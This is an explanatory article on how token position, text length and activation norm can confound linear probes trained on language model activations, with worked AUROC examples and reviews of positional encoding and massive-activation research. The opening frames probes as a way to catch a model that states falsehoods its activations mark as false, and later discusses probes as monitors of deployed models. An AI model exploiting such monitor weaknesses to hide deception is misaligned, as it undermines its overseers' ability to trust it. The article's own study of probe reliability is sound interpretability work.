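# Token position, sequence length and activation norm as confounds in language model probes

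## What does an activation probe measure, and what is a confound?

An activation probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of a text from a language model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing that text. The property might be whether a statement is true or whether a request is harmful. Researchers are interested in probes partly for AI safety. A model can output a false statement even though its activations contain the information that the statement is false, and a probe might then detect the falsehood when the text alone does not reveal it.

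The same activations also contain information about each token's position, the length of the text and the size of the activation vector. If the true statements in a dataset are shorter than the false ones, a probe can score well by detecting length. Whether a probe does this varies from probe to probe and has to be tested empirically.

### From a sentence to a vector

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that, as Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, explains, most commonly learns by predicting the next word from the words before it. Take the sentence "The city of Zagreb is in Japan", an example from Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, who trained probes to separate true factual statements from false ones. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Suppose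 it produces nine: The, city, of, Zag, reb, is, in, Japan and the final period. The token position is the index in this list, so "Japan" has position 8 and the period position 9. (Many models put a special start token in front, which shifts every index by one.)

The model turns each token into a vector, usually of several thousand numbers, and passes the nine vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token and adds it to that token's vector. The running sum is called the residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave the standard account of it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. *Talking Heads* found an example in two language models, where early layers write features into small subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read them out. The attention step in each layer also moves information between tokens, but only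 forwards, so the vector at "reb" depends only on the first five tokens. The earliest vector that can reflect the sentence's falsehood is the one at "Japan".

Before a layer reads the residual stream, it normalizes a copy. Standard layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and applies learned weights; the LLaMA models, which Marks and Tegmark used, skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square instead, again with learned weights. Two vectors that point the same way but differ tenfold in size look almost identical to the next layer. The residual stream itself keeps its size, however, and that is often what a probe receives. So a probe may have direct access to a quantity, the activation norm, that the following layer largely discards. (The norm still matters inside the model, since it determines how far an update of a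 given size can turn the vector.)

The researcher then chooses which vector to give the probe. The token it comes from is the read position. Marks and Tegmark used the final period, in layer 13 of LLaMA-13B. In chat models the choice is less obvious because formatting tokens follow the user's text, and *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) points out that the last token may be the same newline in every prompt. The alternative to a single read position is pooling, which combines several tokens into one input or one score. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) used both methods, reading words from their last token and from the mean over all their tokens.

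### The linear probe and its score

Most probes are linear. Given an activation vector h, the probe computes

score = w·h + b

where w holds one weight per coordinate and b is a constant. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far h lies along it. To find w and b, researchers usually use logistic regression. It converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and adjusts the weights until the labelled examples receive high probabilities for their correct labels. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) gives a typical version of the loss for N sentences sᵢ with labels yᵢ:

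−(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | sᵢ) + α‖w‖²

The second term penalizes large weights, and a separate development set determines its strength α.

Marks and Tegmark also proposed a simpler method, the mass-mean probe, which sets w to the mean vector of the true statements minus the mean vector of the false ones. Any difference between the two means therefore enters w, whether it comes from truth, topic or length. Logistic regression weights these differences in another way, but its loss has no term for truth either, only for agreement with the labels. Restricting the probe to a linear function limits how much it can compute, but not which of the available signals it uses.

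A common measure of success is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Only the order of the scores matters; b has no influence, and neither has any rescaling that preserves the order. When the scores in both classes follow normal distributions, with means μ₁ and μ₀ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀, there is a closed form, which *A placement-value based approach to concave ROC analysis* (2024) states in equivalent notation:

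AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

### Two conditions for a confound

Neuroscientists who decode properties from brain scans met the same problem earlier. *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018) discusses a classifier that predicts gender from structural scans. Men have about 15% larger intracranial volume on average, so the classifier can succeed using brain size alone, while the researcher probably wanted to learn about local differences in anatomy. The paper defines a confound as a variable that is not of primary interest, correlates with the target and is encoded in the data.

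For activation probes this gives two conditions:

1. The variable differs between the labelled classes.
2. It can be decoded from the activations.

A variable can inflate a probe's score only if it is correlated with the label and the activations encode it. If an annotator wrote all the false statements on a Tuesday, the weekday differs between the classes, but it isn't in the model's input, so the activations don't encode it. Conversely, a variable can be encoded but unrelated to the label. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) uses prompts that list 20 objects in 20 boxes, and shuffles the objects across positions from prompt to prompt. One probe predicts a box's place in the list, and another predicts which object the box contains. List position cannot help the second probe, however strongly the activations encode it, because it is independent of the label.

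Because the definition includes the words "not of primary interest", whether a variable is a confound depends on the researcher's purpose. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how many tokens a model has yet to write, so length is their target rather than a confound. Snoek and colleagues add that a researcher who only wants accurate predictions may welcome any correlated variable, provided that the correlation also holds in the population of interest. This condition is hard to meet for a probe meant to monitor a deployed model, because the length difference in a training set often reflects how somebody assembled the set.

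### How much length alone can score

Suppose a dataset in which true statements average 20 tokens and false ones 26, because the authors of the false ones added invented detail. Lengths in both classes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 6. A rule that knows nothing about truth and simply ranks shorter statements as more likely to be true then reaches

AUROC = Φ((26 − 20) / √(6² + 6²)) = Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.76

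If the classes are equally large, labeling statements shorter than 23 tokens true and the rest false is correct 69% of the time. A gap of 3 tokens would lower the AUROC to about 0.64, and a gap of 12 would raise it to 0.92.

Length alone could produce a score of 0.76, but a probe with that score may instead rely on truth alone or on both signals. Suppose that the activations also carry truth, separated as clearly as length (one standard deviation between the class means) and with independent noise. A probe that weights both signals equally then scores Φ(1), or 0.84. If it is applied without retraining to new statements whose lengths have the same distribution in both classes, its score falls to Φ(1/2), or 0.69, because length now adds only noise. A probe for truth alone would still score 0.76. The probe that uses both signals does detect truth, but its original score overstated how well.

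### Why a random held-out split does not help

Researchers routinely test a probe on held-out data to check that it hasn't just memorized its training examples. This doesn't detect a confound, because a random split leaves the confound in both the training and test data. In the example above, the held-out true statements again average 20 tokens and the held-out false ones 26, so the length rule scores 0.76 there too. A larger test set would only make that estimate more precise. Control tasks with random labels, another common safeguard, also test for memorization.

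In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict cancer from mammograms with all breast tissue removed, leaving only the printed markers for side and view. On American exams from women who were not in the training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.691. In that collection, cancer was about twice as common among images without markers (2.6% against 1.2%). In a British collection, where the two rates were closer, the model scored 0.542. Mixing sources had a related effect on their full model, which scored 0.945 on both collections together but 0.838 and 0.892 on each separately. Cancer was far more common in the British exams, so recognizing the country helped the model rank exams when the test included both countries.

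Testing a probe on a dataset constructed differently can reveal a confound that a random split would miss. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on statements of the form "x is larger than y" generalized poorly to "x is smaller than y". They suggested that models also represent features that correlate with truth only on narrow datasets. Yet probes trained only on numerical comparisons classified statements about Spanish–English translation with at least 92% accuracy, which a feature specific to numbers is unlikely to explain. Such transfer is evidence against a confound only if the confound's relation to the label changes between the datasets. For example, if false statements are longer in both datasets, a probe that detects length will also transfer.

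### Decodable information and used information

Even when a probe reads the intended property, the model itself may not use that information. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that this is because researchers train the probe after the model, and the probe's performance does not depend on what the model goes on to predict. High accuracy shows that the information is present in a form the probe can extract.

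To test whether a model uses the information a probe decodes, one has to intervene on the model's internal states. Belinkov reviews mixed results from such tests. Giulianelli and colleagues changed a model's internal states along the gradients of a probe for grammatical number, and the model improved on sentences designed to test subject–verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues repeatedly trained linear probes and removed the directions they found. They concluded that high probe accuracy does not necessarily mean that the removal will make language modelling much worse.

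In a removal experiment, deleting a probe's direction from the activations can make that probe fail even if the information remains in other directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore recommends training a new probe on the altered activations before interpreting the result. In its experiments, erasing a whole subspace did remove the information from every linear probe the experimenters could fit, and the models turned out to depend on it. But in every pretrained model tested, the layer where a probe read the information best differed from the layer where deleting the probe's direction harmed the model most.

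Merzouk and colleagues added their length probe's direction to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B while it solved school mathematics problems. The mean answer length was 227 tokens without the addition and ranged from 155 to 283 with it, depending on its sign and strength. They still decline to conclude that the model uses this length estimate when nothing is added, and they ran no comparison with random directions.

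A successful intervention does not establish what a probe measures. A direction that represents length can still influence the model's behaviour, but it is a poor truth probe.

### Position, length and norm

Token position is a property of a token, sequence length of a text, and activation norm of a vector. In a model with 40 layers, the nine-token sentence about Zagreb has nine positions, one length and, counting one vector per token after each layer, 360 norms. How well the three can be distinguished depends on the position at which the probe reads activations.

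| Variable | Belongs to | Read at "reb" | Read at the final period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token position | a token | 5 | 9 |
| Sequence length | a text | 9, but the vector can hold only a guess at it | 9 |
| Activation norm | a vector | norm of the fifth vector | norm of the ninth vector |

When the probe reads the last token, position equals length. Relative position is 1 for every text, so it can't help distinguish them. The norm has a single value per text and layer, and if it rises or falls with position, it varies with length too. In the example with 20 and 26 tokens, the final periods are at positions 20 and 26 on average, so position alone gives an AUROC of 0.76, as length does. If the norm rose steadily with position and depended on nothing else, it would also give 0.76, because AUROC depends only on how the texts are ranked. Real norms also vary with the token and its context, so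 they follow length less closely.

Reading the activation at the tenth token of every statement would keep position constant. The probe could then use length only to the extent that the first ten tokens predict it, but in many statements the word that makes the claim true or false comes after the tenth token.

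## How do language models encode token position and text length?

Attention, the step that moves information between tokens, does not depend on their order unless the model's design makes it do so. To update the token at position t, an attention head computes a query vector from that token, and a key vector and a value vector from every token it can attend to. The dot product of the query with each key is a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The head uses these weights to average the values, applies another linear map, and adds the result to the residual stream at t. Shuffling the other tokens that the head can attend to would leave this average unchanged.

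Designers encode token order either by adding a position embedding to the input or by changing the attention scores. Most language models also have a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and this mask reveals position too. When a probe reads the last token, that token's position gives the text length, so length needs no separate mechanism.

### Position embeddings in the input

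GPT-3 and OPT use a learned table with one vector per position. As Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues explain in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023), the model adds the vector p for position j to the embedding e of the token that stands there:

h_j = e_j + p_j

The original transformer also added a position vector to each token embedding, but it used fixed sine and cosine waves instead of a learned table. In both cases, the residual stream contains the position before the first layer runs. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the position vector stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

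Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, trained linear probes to predict a token's index in small six-layer models. With learned position embeddings, the probe reached an R² of 0.99 in the earliest layers (1 is perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean), but R² fell below 0.4 in the last layer. They attribute the drop to the training task of filling in hidden words, which does little to make the final layer preserve position. Position can therefore confound a probe much more at some layers than at others.

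### Rotary embeddings

The LLaMA models and many later ones use rotary embeddings, which leave the token's own vector alone and act only inside attention. Before taking the dot product, the model rotates the query at position t by an angle tθ and the key at position i by iθ. In two dimensions, with R standing for a rotation, the score becomes

score = qᵀ R^((i−t)θ) k

so it depends on the two tokens and on the distance between them. With θ = 10°, for example, a query at position 9 turns by 90° and a key at position 5 by 50°. The difference is 40°, and it would also be 40° for positions 109 and 105. For longer vectors, the model rotates each pair of coordinates by its own angle. ALiBi, the method in the BLOOM models, also works on the scores, by subtracting a penalty that grows with distance.

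Neither method writes a position vector into the residual stream, but both change the attention weights and so affect the weighted average that goes into the stream. As one might expect, Lequeu and colleagues found absolute position hard to decode from such a model. With rotary embeddings, R² ranged from 0.06 to 0.32 across the six layers. But their models were bidirectional, so every token attended to the whole text. Most generative language models also have a causal mask.

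### What the causal mask reveals

With a causal mask, the tenth token has ten tokens in view and the hundredth has a hundred. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that a single attention head can convert this count into a number in the residual stream, even in a model with no positional encoding at all. Their construction works as follows:

1. Every text begins with a special start token. One coordinate of the embedding is 1 for this token and 0 for all others.
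2. The head gives every token in view the same score, so each of t tokens receives the weight 1/t.
3. The head averages the special coordinate over the tokens in view. Only the start token contributes, and the result is 1/t.

If the start token has position 1, the token "reb" in the sentence about Zagreb moves to position 6 and receives 1/6, or about 0.17. The final period, at position 10, receives 0.1. A feed-forward layer can then compute t from 1/t. But the difference in value between neighboring tokens shrinks quickly, from about 0.009 between positions 10 and 11 to about one millionth between positions 1,000 and 1,001.

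The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* by training models with 1.3 billion parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens, with and without encodings. The model without encodings had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 13.10, compared with 13.05 for the model with learned position embeddings. They then trained a small nonlinear probe on each layer to predict each token's position. In the model without encodings, the probe did no better than chance at the first layer, but position became decodable within four layers. By the middle layers, the probe was about as accurate as in the model with learned embeddings. It was most precise near the beginning of the text, as would be expected from a signal like 1/t.

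By contrast, a model without a causal mask, which fills in hidden words and attends in both directions, reached a perplexity of 147 without position encodings and about 4 with them. This supports the explanation that the causal mask supplies the missing position information.

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, found strong positional information in a randomly initialized model without positional encodings. The size of an attention head's output can depend on position because an average over many unrelated vectors tends to be smaller than an average over few. If the value vectors were independent and equally weighted, the variance of the output at position t would fall as 1/t, so at position 100 it would be a quarter of the variance at position 25. The shrinkage persisted in a fully trained model.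 *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) found that, in almost all layers, a probe predicted position better from the cosine similarity between a token's attention output and that of the last token than from the variance.

Individual neurons can also encode position. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) compared two models with 125 million parameters, one with positional encodings and one without, and found neurons with strong positional patterns in both. The model without encodings lacked the oscillating neurons that together identify a position accurately. Its positional neurons followed coarser patterns, such as whether the position exceeds a certain value. Even a coarse pattern may be enough to confound a probe. In the earlier example, where statements averaged 20 and 26 tokens, a neuron that switched on at position 23 would be enough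 to classify 69% of them correctly.

### Separating position from content by averaging

To see how much of an activation depends on position, one can average over many texts so that their content cancels out. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, take C texts of T tokens each and split the vector of text c at position t, in a given layer, into four parts:

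h(c,t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c,t)

- μ is the mean of all C × T vectors.
- pos(t) is the mean over all texts of the vectors at position t, minus μ.
- ctx(c) is the mean over all positions of the vectors in text c, minus μ.
- resid(c,t) is whatever remains.

Take two texts of three tokens, with activations of only two numbers:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | (1, 5) | (3, 4) | (5, 6) |
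| Text B | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (5, 0) |

The mean of all six vectors is μ = (3, 3). The two vectors at position 1 average (1, 3), so pos(1) = (−2, 0). Similarly, pos(2) = (0, 0) and pos(3) = (2, 0). The vectors of text A average (3, 5), so ctx(A) = (0, 2). The same calculation for text B gives ctx(B) = (0, −2). For the last token of text A, the mean, position and context parts add up to (3, 3) + (2, 0) + (0, 2) = (5, 5). The actual vector is (5, 6), so the residual is (0, 1).

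Now suppose A is a true statement, B is a false one, and a researcher computes a mass-mean probe from only these two texts. If the researcher reads both at position 3, the difference A − B is (0, 6), so the first coordinate, which encodes position, is zero. If A ends at position 2 and B at position 3, the difference is (3, 4) − (5, 0) = (−2, 4), and the probe gives lower scores to later tokens regardless of their content. In general, a linear probe's score contains the term w·pos(t). This term is the same for all texts read at the same position, so it cannot affect how the probe ranks them.

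Song and Zhong found that the vectors pos(t) in trained models trace a smooth curve, often a spiral, in a few dimensions. They estimated about 11 dimensions for GPT-2 and 9 for Llama 2, although the activations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates. *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (Lu and Guo, 2023) also reports a helix in both halves of an encoder–decoder model. A spiral need not rise steadily along any single direction. But a short stretch of the curve, such as positions 20 to 26, is nearly straight, so a linear probe can rank those positions.

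The size of the positional part varied greatly between models. Its norm, relative to that of the activations after subtracting μ, averaged 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2, which has learned position embeddings, about 0.3 in BLOOM, and 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2, which has rotary embeddings. The norm here measures the extent along the most extended direction, so these figures are not shares of the variance. The order fits the mechanisms above, but the models also differ in size and training data. Position can still be decoded when the positional part is small, because logistic regression can give a large weight to a weak signal with little noise.

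The positional and context vectors were also nearly perpendicular in GPT-2, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.05, and somewhat less so in Llama 2, at 0.19 to 0.32. A probe can therefore detect a text's topic without being affected by position, but training may not produce such a probe if position helps to predict the labels.

### Position in newer rotary models

Song and Zhong's paper is from early 2024, and the newest model it covers is Llama 2. More recent work on rotary models has mostly measured something slightly different from token position. *Shifting Mechanisms*, the study with 20 objects in 20 boxes, compared 665-million-parameter models that differ only in how they handle position and attention span. With rotary embeddings and full attention in every layer, a linear probe for a box's place in the list was 94.8% accurate, compared with 5% for guessing. Restricting half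 of the layers to a 128-token attention window lowered accuracy to 91.6%, and also removing rotary embeddings from the full-attention layers lowered it to 82.7%. A probe for the object in the box stayed near 99% throughout.

The design of the model affects how well a probe can decode order, and several recent model families, including Command R7B and SmolLM3, omit rotary embeddings from some layers. But 82.7% is still far above chance. An entry's place in a list also differs from its token position, though the two nearly coincide if all entries have similar lengths.

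More direct evidence comes from Gemma 2 2B, which has rotary embeddings in every layer. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied it with sparse autoencoders in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a large set of learned directions, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Most latents respond to few tokens, but some are active on more than 10% of tokens, and Sun and colleagues investigated what these dense latents represent.

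The researchers projected the residual stream for 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens onto the direction of each dense latent. They then computed the Spearman (rank) correlation ρ between this projection and each token's distance from the start of the input, from the last newline and from the last period. They classed a latent as position-tracking if |ρ| exceeded 0.4. Latents that track distance from the start of the context appeared throughout the model, while those that track distance from the start of the paragraph or sentence were prominent only before layer 10. The paragraph latents did not respond to artificially inserted newlines, which suggests that they follow real paragraph breaks.

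A correlation of 0.4 is a fairly loose criterion. In the example of 20 and 26 tokens, a direction that correlated at 0.4 with length within each class would give an AUROC of about 0.61 on its own, compared with 0.76 for exact length. A correlation over 1,024 positions also doesn't show how well the direction separates positions as close as 20 and 26. But a probe can combine many directions.

The sentence latents show that the decomposition by averages leaves some positional information out of pos(t). Sentences start at different positions in different texts, so the distance from the start of a sentence mostly averages out of pos(t) and ends up in the residual. Subtracting pos(t) from the activations would not remove this information, so a probe that reads the final period of a paragraph could still pick up the length of its last sentence.

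### The length of an answer not yet written

Before the end of a text, a token's vector can contain only an estimate of the final length. For text that the model writes itself, this estimate is often informative. Merzouk and colleagues define the remaining length at token t of an answer with T tokens as

r(t) = T − t

and predict it with linear probes that receive the activations of all layers together. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven datasets.

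One of their probes reads the last token of the prompt and predicts T before the model has written anything. The baseline always predicts the median answer length in the test set. On GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems, the probe was off by 42.3 tokens on average for Llama-3.1-8B, and the baseline by 58.7. Across models and natural-language datasets, the probe's error was 0.57 to 0.88 times the baseline's. When the prompt asked the model to count down from a given number, which fixes the length, the probe's error for Llama was about 5 tokens, compared with about 150 for the baseline.

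No predictor could give the exact length of answers to the mathematics problems, because the model samples its words partly at random. When Merzouk and colleagues generated ten answers to each GSM8K prompt, each answer's length differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. With this figure as the lower limit on error, the probe achieved 69% of the possible improvement over the constant prediction.

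Some of that improvement doesn't require activations. A regression on the prompt's length and word frequencies achieved about half of the probe's gain, with an error of 50.5 tokens. Using only the length features gave an error of 52.4 tokens. The probe's remaining advantage could come from a better representation of the problem or from information about how this model tends to answer.

A different probe reads every token of the answer and predicts how many are left. Here the constant median is a weak baseline, since a probe could beat it just by detecting how many tokens the model has already written. The countdown baseline is stricter. It takes the estimate from the end of the prompt and subtracts one for each new token, so it knows the position exactly. The mean errors for Llama-3.1-8B, in tokens, were:

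| Dataset | Constant median | Countdown | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts-1k (long reasoning) | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
| TriviaQA (short factual questions) | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

The probe beat the constant in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. It beat the countdown by more than one token in 13, came within a token of it in two and did worse in five. So in most cases, activations during the answer contain information about the remaining length that the elapsed position and the initial estimate don't provide. This signal could also help a probe track progress through a reasoning trace.

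These figures cover only answers that ended within 1,024 tokens. This limit excluded about a third of Llama's OpenThoughts answers, presumably including many of the longest. Probes trained on one natural-language dataset and tested on another did better than always guessing the second dataset's median in 29 of 44 cases. Probes trained on counting tasks did so in 2 of 28. A direction that predicts remaining length on one kind of text may therefore work poorly on another.

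This result means that matching prompts for length may not be enough when a probe reads prompts. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to distinguish easy from hard mathematics problems, using only 50-token prompts. The model writes longer answers to the hard problems, and the vector at the last prompt token contains an estimate of that length. If the estimates average 200 tokens for easy problems and 250 for hard ones, with a standard deviation of 50 in each class, they alone separate the classes with an AUROC of 0.76. Estimated answer length then meets both conditions for a confound, even though prompt length and token position are constant.

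The researcher can check for this by generating the answers and comparing their lengths between the classes. A difference is harder to interpret, because if hard problems need longer solutions, expected length is partly a consequence of difficulty. Removing it could then remove some of what the probe is meant to measure.

### Do models use this information?

Position and length can confound a probe if they can be decoded from a model's activations, whether or not the model relies on them. The evidence on whether models do rely on them varies by signal.

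In their model without positional encodings, Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen one, and the average loss for predicting that token rose from about 4 to about 11. They conclude that the model uses the positional information it acquires. The experiment shows that the order of the earlier tokens matters. But shuffling does not change how many there are, so the chosen token kept its absolute position, and the result provides little evidence about whether the model uses absolute position.

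Activation patching gives stronger evidence that models use order. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, the researchers ran a model on two prompts, each with a list of objects in boxes and a question about where one object is. They copied a residual-stream vector from one run into the other and checked which box the model named. If it named the box at the corresponding place in the list, the vector had conveyed a place rather than an object or a box name. Among predictions that fitted one of the three retrieval mechanisms studied, the positional mechanism accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5 72B and 22% in Gemma-4 2B. It was the most common mechanism in all 13 models that apply rotary embeddings uniformly, and in none of the nine that vary them between layers. These results show that the models use list order, but they don't establish that the models use the direction a token-position probe would find.

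The question is still open for remaining length, because adding the probe's direction, as Merzouk and colleagues did, does not settle it. They also found that the estimated remaining length for Qwen3-4B rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", but fell by 0.7 at comparable tokens elsewhere. The model may have encoded that more work was coming, or the probe may have learned a positive weight for the word "Wait", since the comparison did not hold the word constant. To settle the question, they suggest removing or replacing the natural activity along the direction and checking whether answer length changes.

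## When does the size of an activation carry the label?

Activation norms vary across layers, positions and texts, but only some of this variation can help a probe separate the classes.

### Growth from layer to layer

In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the norm of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, a nearly fivefold increase. One proposed explanation is that layers can reduce the influence of old features more easily by writing new ones slightly larger than by erasing the old ones. Erasing a feature exactly requires its size in the residual stream, but layer normalization gives each layer only a normalized copy of the stream. At this growth rate, a feature written at layer 5 shrinks to about a fifth of its original share of the stream by layer 41.

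Part of the growth comes from the weights themselves, since the feed-forward steps of layers 30 to 43 produce increasingly large outputs even for random inputs of constant size. Explanations of why training produces such weights are still guesses. In some other models, the norm falls over part of the network.

This growth does not help a probe that reads a single layer, because it affects both classes alike. But *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that it can distort comparisons between layers. Reblitz-Richardson trained linear probes on each of the 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B to distinguish moral from neutral sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", then added Gaussian noise to the test activations and recorded the lowest noise level at which a probe's accuracy fell below 60%. After 36,000 training steps, late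 layers tolerated about seven times as much noise as early ones, which suggests that they represent the distinction more robustly.

However, a typical coordinate (measured by the root mean square) was about 0.13 in the early layers and 1.0 in the late ones. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 is therefore nearly eight times as large as the signal in an early layer, but about the same size in a late one. Reblitz-Richardson rescaled every layer to the same root mean square, retrained the probes and repeated the test. The ratio fell to about 2. Even the remaining difference may not reflect robustness, because the noise was equally strong in all directions, while the activations vary more in some directions than in others, in a pattern that differs between layers.

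The same problem arises between models. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned one copy of OLMo-2 1B on repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong" and two others on ordinary prose. Probe accuracy was 74% to 75% for all three, but the first copy had activations about 10% smaller and tolerated 29% to 37% less noise than the others. When the noise was measured relative to activation size, the gap was 22% to 27%. So activation size accounted for some of the difference in noise tolerance, but not most of it.

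### The first token

In many models, a few coordinates of the first token's vector are several orders of magnitude larger than typical values, and these are called massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, tested the whole vocabulary of seven Llama and Qwen models and found that over 98% of tokens produce massive activations when they come first. The same tokens rarely do so later in the text, so the cause is the position rather than the word. One or two early layers add the extreme values and layers near the end cancel them, so they are present in the input to a probe on a middle layer but may be absent at the final layer.

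The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers transform it nearly the same way in every text. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, this transformation turns the token's vector towards a direction that a feed-forward layer strongly amplifies. The details are disputed. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an earlier explanation holds for only a few models, and attributes the effect to a single coordinate in the feed-forward layer's input.

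Tokens with massive activations usually receive a large share of the attention from later tokens, which makes them attention sinks. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2, and *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that from layer 3 onwards most attention goes to the two tokens that have them. But attention sinks don't require massive activations. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with an extra normalization step at the output of each block, its largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while attention sinks remained almost as common.

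Periods and newlines can develop massive activations too. If the final period did so more often in one class, its norm would separate the classes for a probe that reads it. The effect also depends on which vector the probe reads. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) shows that the first token has a large residual-stream vector but unusually small key and value vectors.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured how much norms vary at three quarters of the depth of seven models. The table gives the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, for four of them, averaged over ten text collections:

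| Tokens measured | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B (base model) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last of the prompt | 8.0% | 8.8% | 7.2% | 52.7% |
| All of the prompt | 140.0% | 126.1% | 478.8% | 99.6% |
| Generated text | 12.5% | 89.6% | 11.0% | 21.1% |

In the Llama and Qwen models, much of the variation in norm among prompt tokens comes from the first few tokens, and the norm is fairly stable after that. A probe that always reads the last prompt token of these models therefore receives vectors of similar size. Gemma's norms vary more, which Aparin and Gaintseva attribute to where the model applies normalization.

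### Averaging over texts of different lengths

Mean pooling can make the norm depend on length even if no individual token's norm does. Suppose that the vector at token i of a text with n tokens is

hᵢ = μ + εᵢ

where μ is the same for all tokens and texts, and εᵢ is random noise with mean zero and expected squared length σ². The pooled vector is m = μ + ε̄, where ε̄ is the mean of the n noise vectors. Its squared norm is

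‖m‖² = ‖μ‖² + 2μ·ε̄ + ‖ε̄‖²

The middle term is zero on average. The last term equals the sum of all products εᵢ·εⱼ, divided by n². If the noise is independent between tokens, products of different tokens average zero, which leaves n products of a token with itself, each averaging σ². Therefore

E‖m‖² = ‖μ‖² + σ²/n

For example, let ‖μ‖² = 100 and σ² = 900. The expected squared norm is 100 + 90 = 190 for a text of 10 tokens and 100 + 9 = 109 for one of 100 tokens. The root-mean-square norms are about 13.8 and 10.4. Shorter texts have larger pooled vectors because averaging over fewer tokens cancels less of the noise.

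In real text, the tokens are correlated. If the average product of two different tokens' noise is ρσ², the formula becomes

E‖m‖² = ‖μ‖² + σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

A correlation shared by all tokens, such as one due to the text's topic, does not cancel out in longer texts, so it weakens the relative effect of length. Correlation between neighbors only can strengthen it. If the noise is identical within runs of five tokens, for instance, a text of 10 tokens contains only two independent noise vectors. With the same ‖μ‖² and σ² as before, the root-mean-square norms are:

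| Text length | Independent noise | ρ = 0.1 for all pairs | Identical noise in runs of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 13.8 | 16.5 | 23.5 |
| 100 tokens | 10.4 | 14.1 | 12.0 |
| Ratio | 1.32 | 1.17 | 1.95 |

Natural text probably has both kinds of correlation, so researchers have to measure the size of the effect for each model and dataset.

### When a linear probe can use the norm

A linear probe is sensitive to scale because multiplying an activation h by a factor c changes its score from w·h + b to c(w·h) + b. If w·h = 4 and b = −5, the score is −1. Making h 50% longer raises the score to 6 − 5 = 1, which puts h in the other class although its direction hasn't changed.

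But in the pooling example, the short texts' activations have larger norms because of noise that points in a different direction in each text, not because they are scaled-up copies of the long texts' activations. The expected score is w·μ + b at every text length, so the difference in norm doesn't help a linear probe. If all 10-token texts were in one class and all 100-token texts in the other, and the noise were normally distributed, any linear probe would have an expected AUROC of 0.5 on new texts. A classifier that used only the norm could separate the same texts almost perfectly if the noise were spread over thousands of coordinates. A nonlinear probe could also learn to do this.

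Text length affects how widely a linear probe's scores vary. In this example, the variance of the scores is ten times as large for the short texts, so a monitor that flags only very high scores would flag short texts more often.

The first token gives a linear probe a more direct way to detect length. If its vector is f, it contributes f/n to the mean over n tokens. If ‖f‖ = 1,000, this contribution has a norm of 50 in a 20-token statement and about 38 in a 26-token one. Once massive activations have formed, f points in almost the same direction in every text, so a probe can measure f/n along that direction and rank the statements by length.

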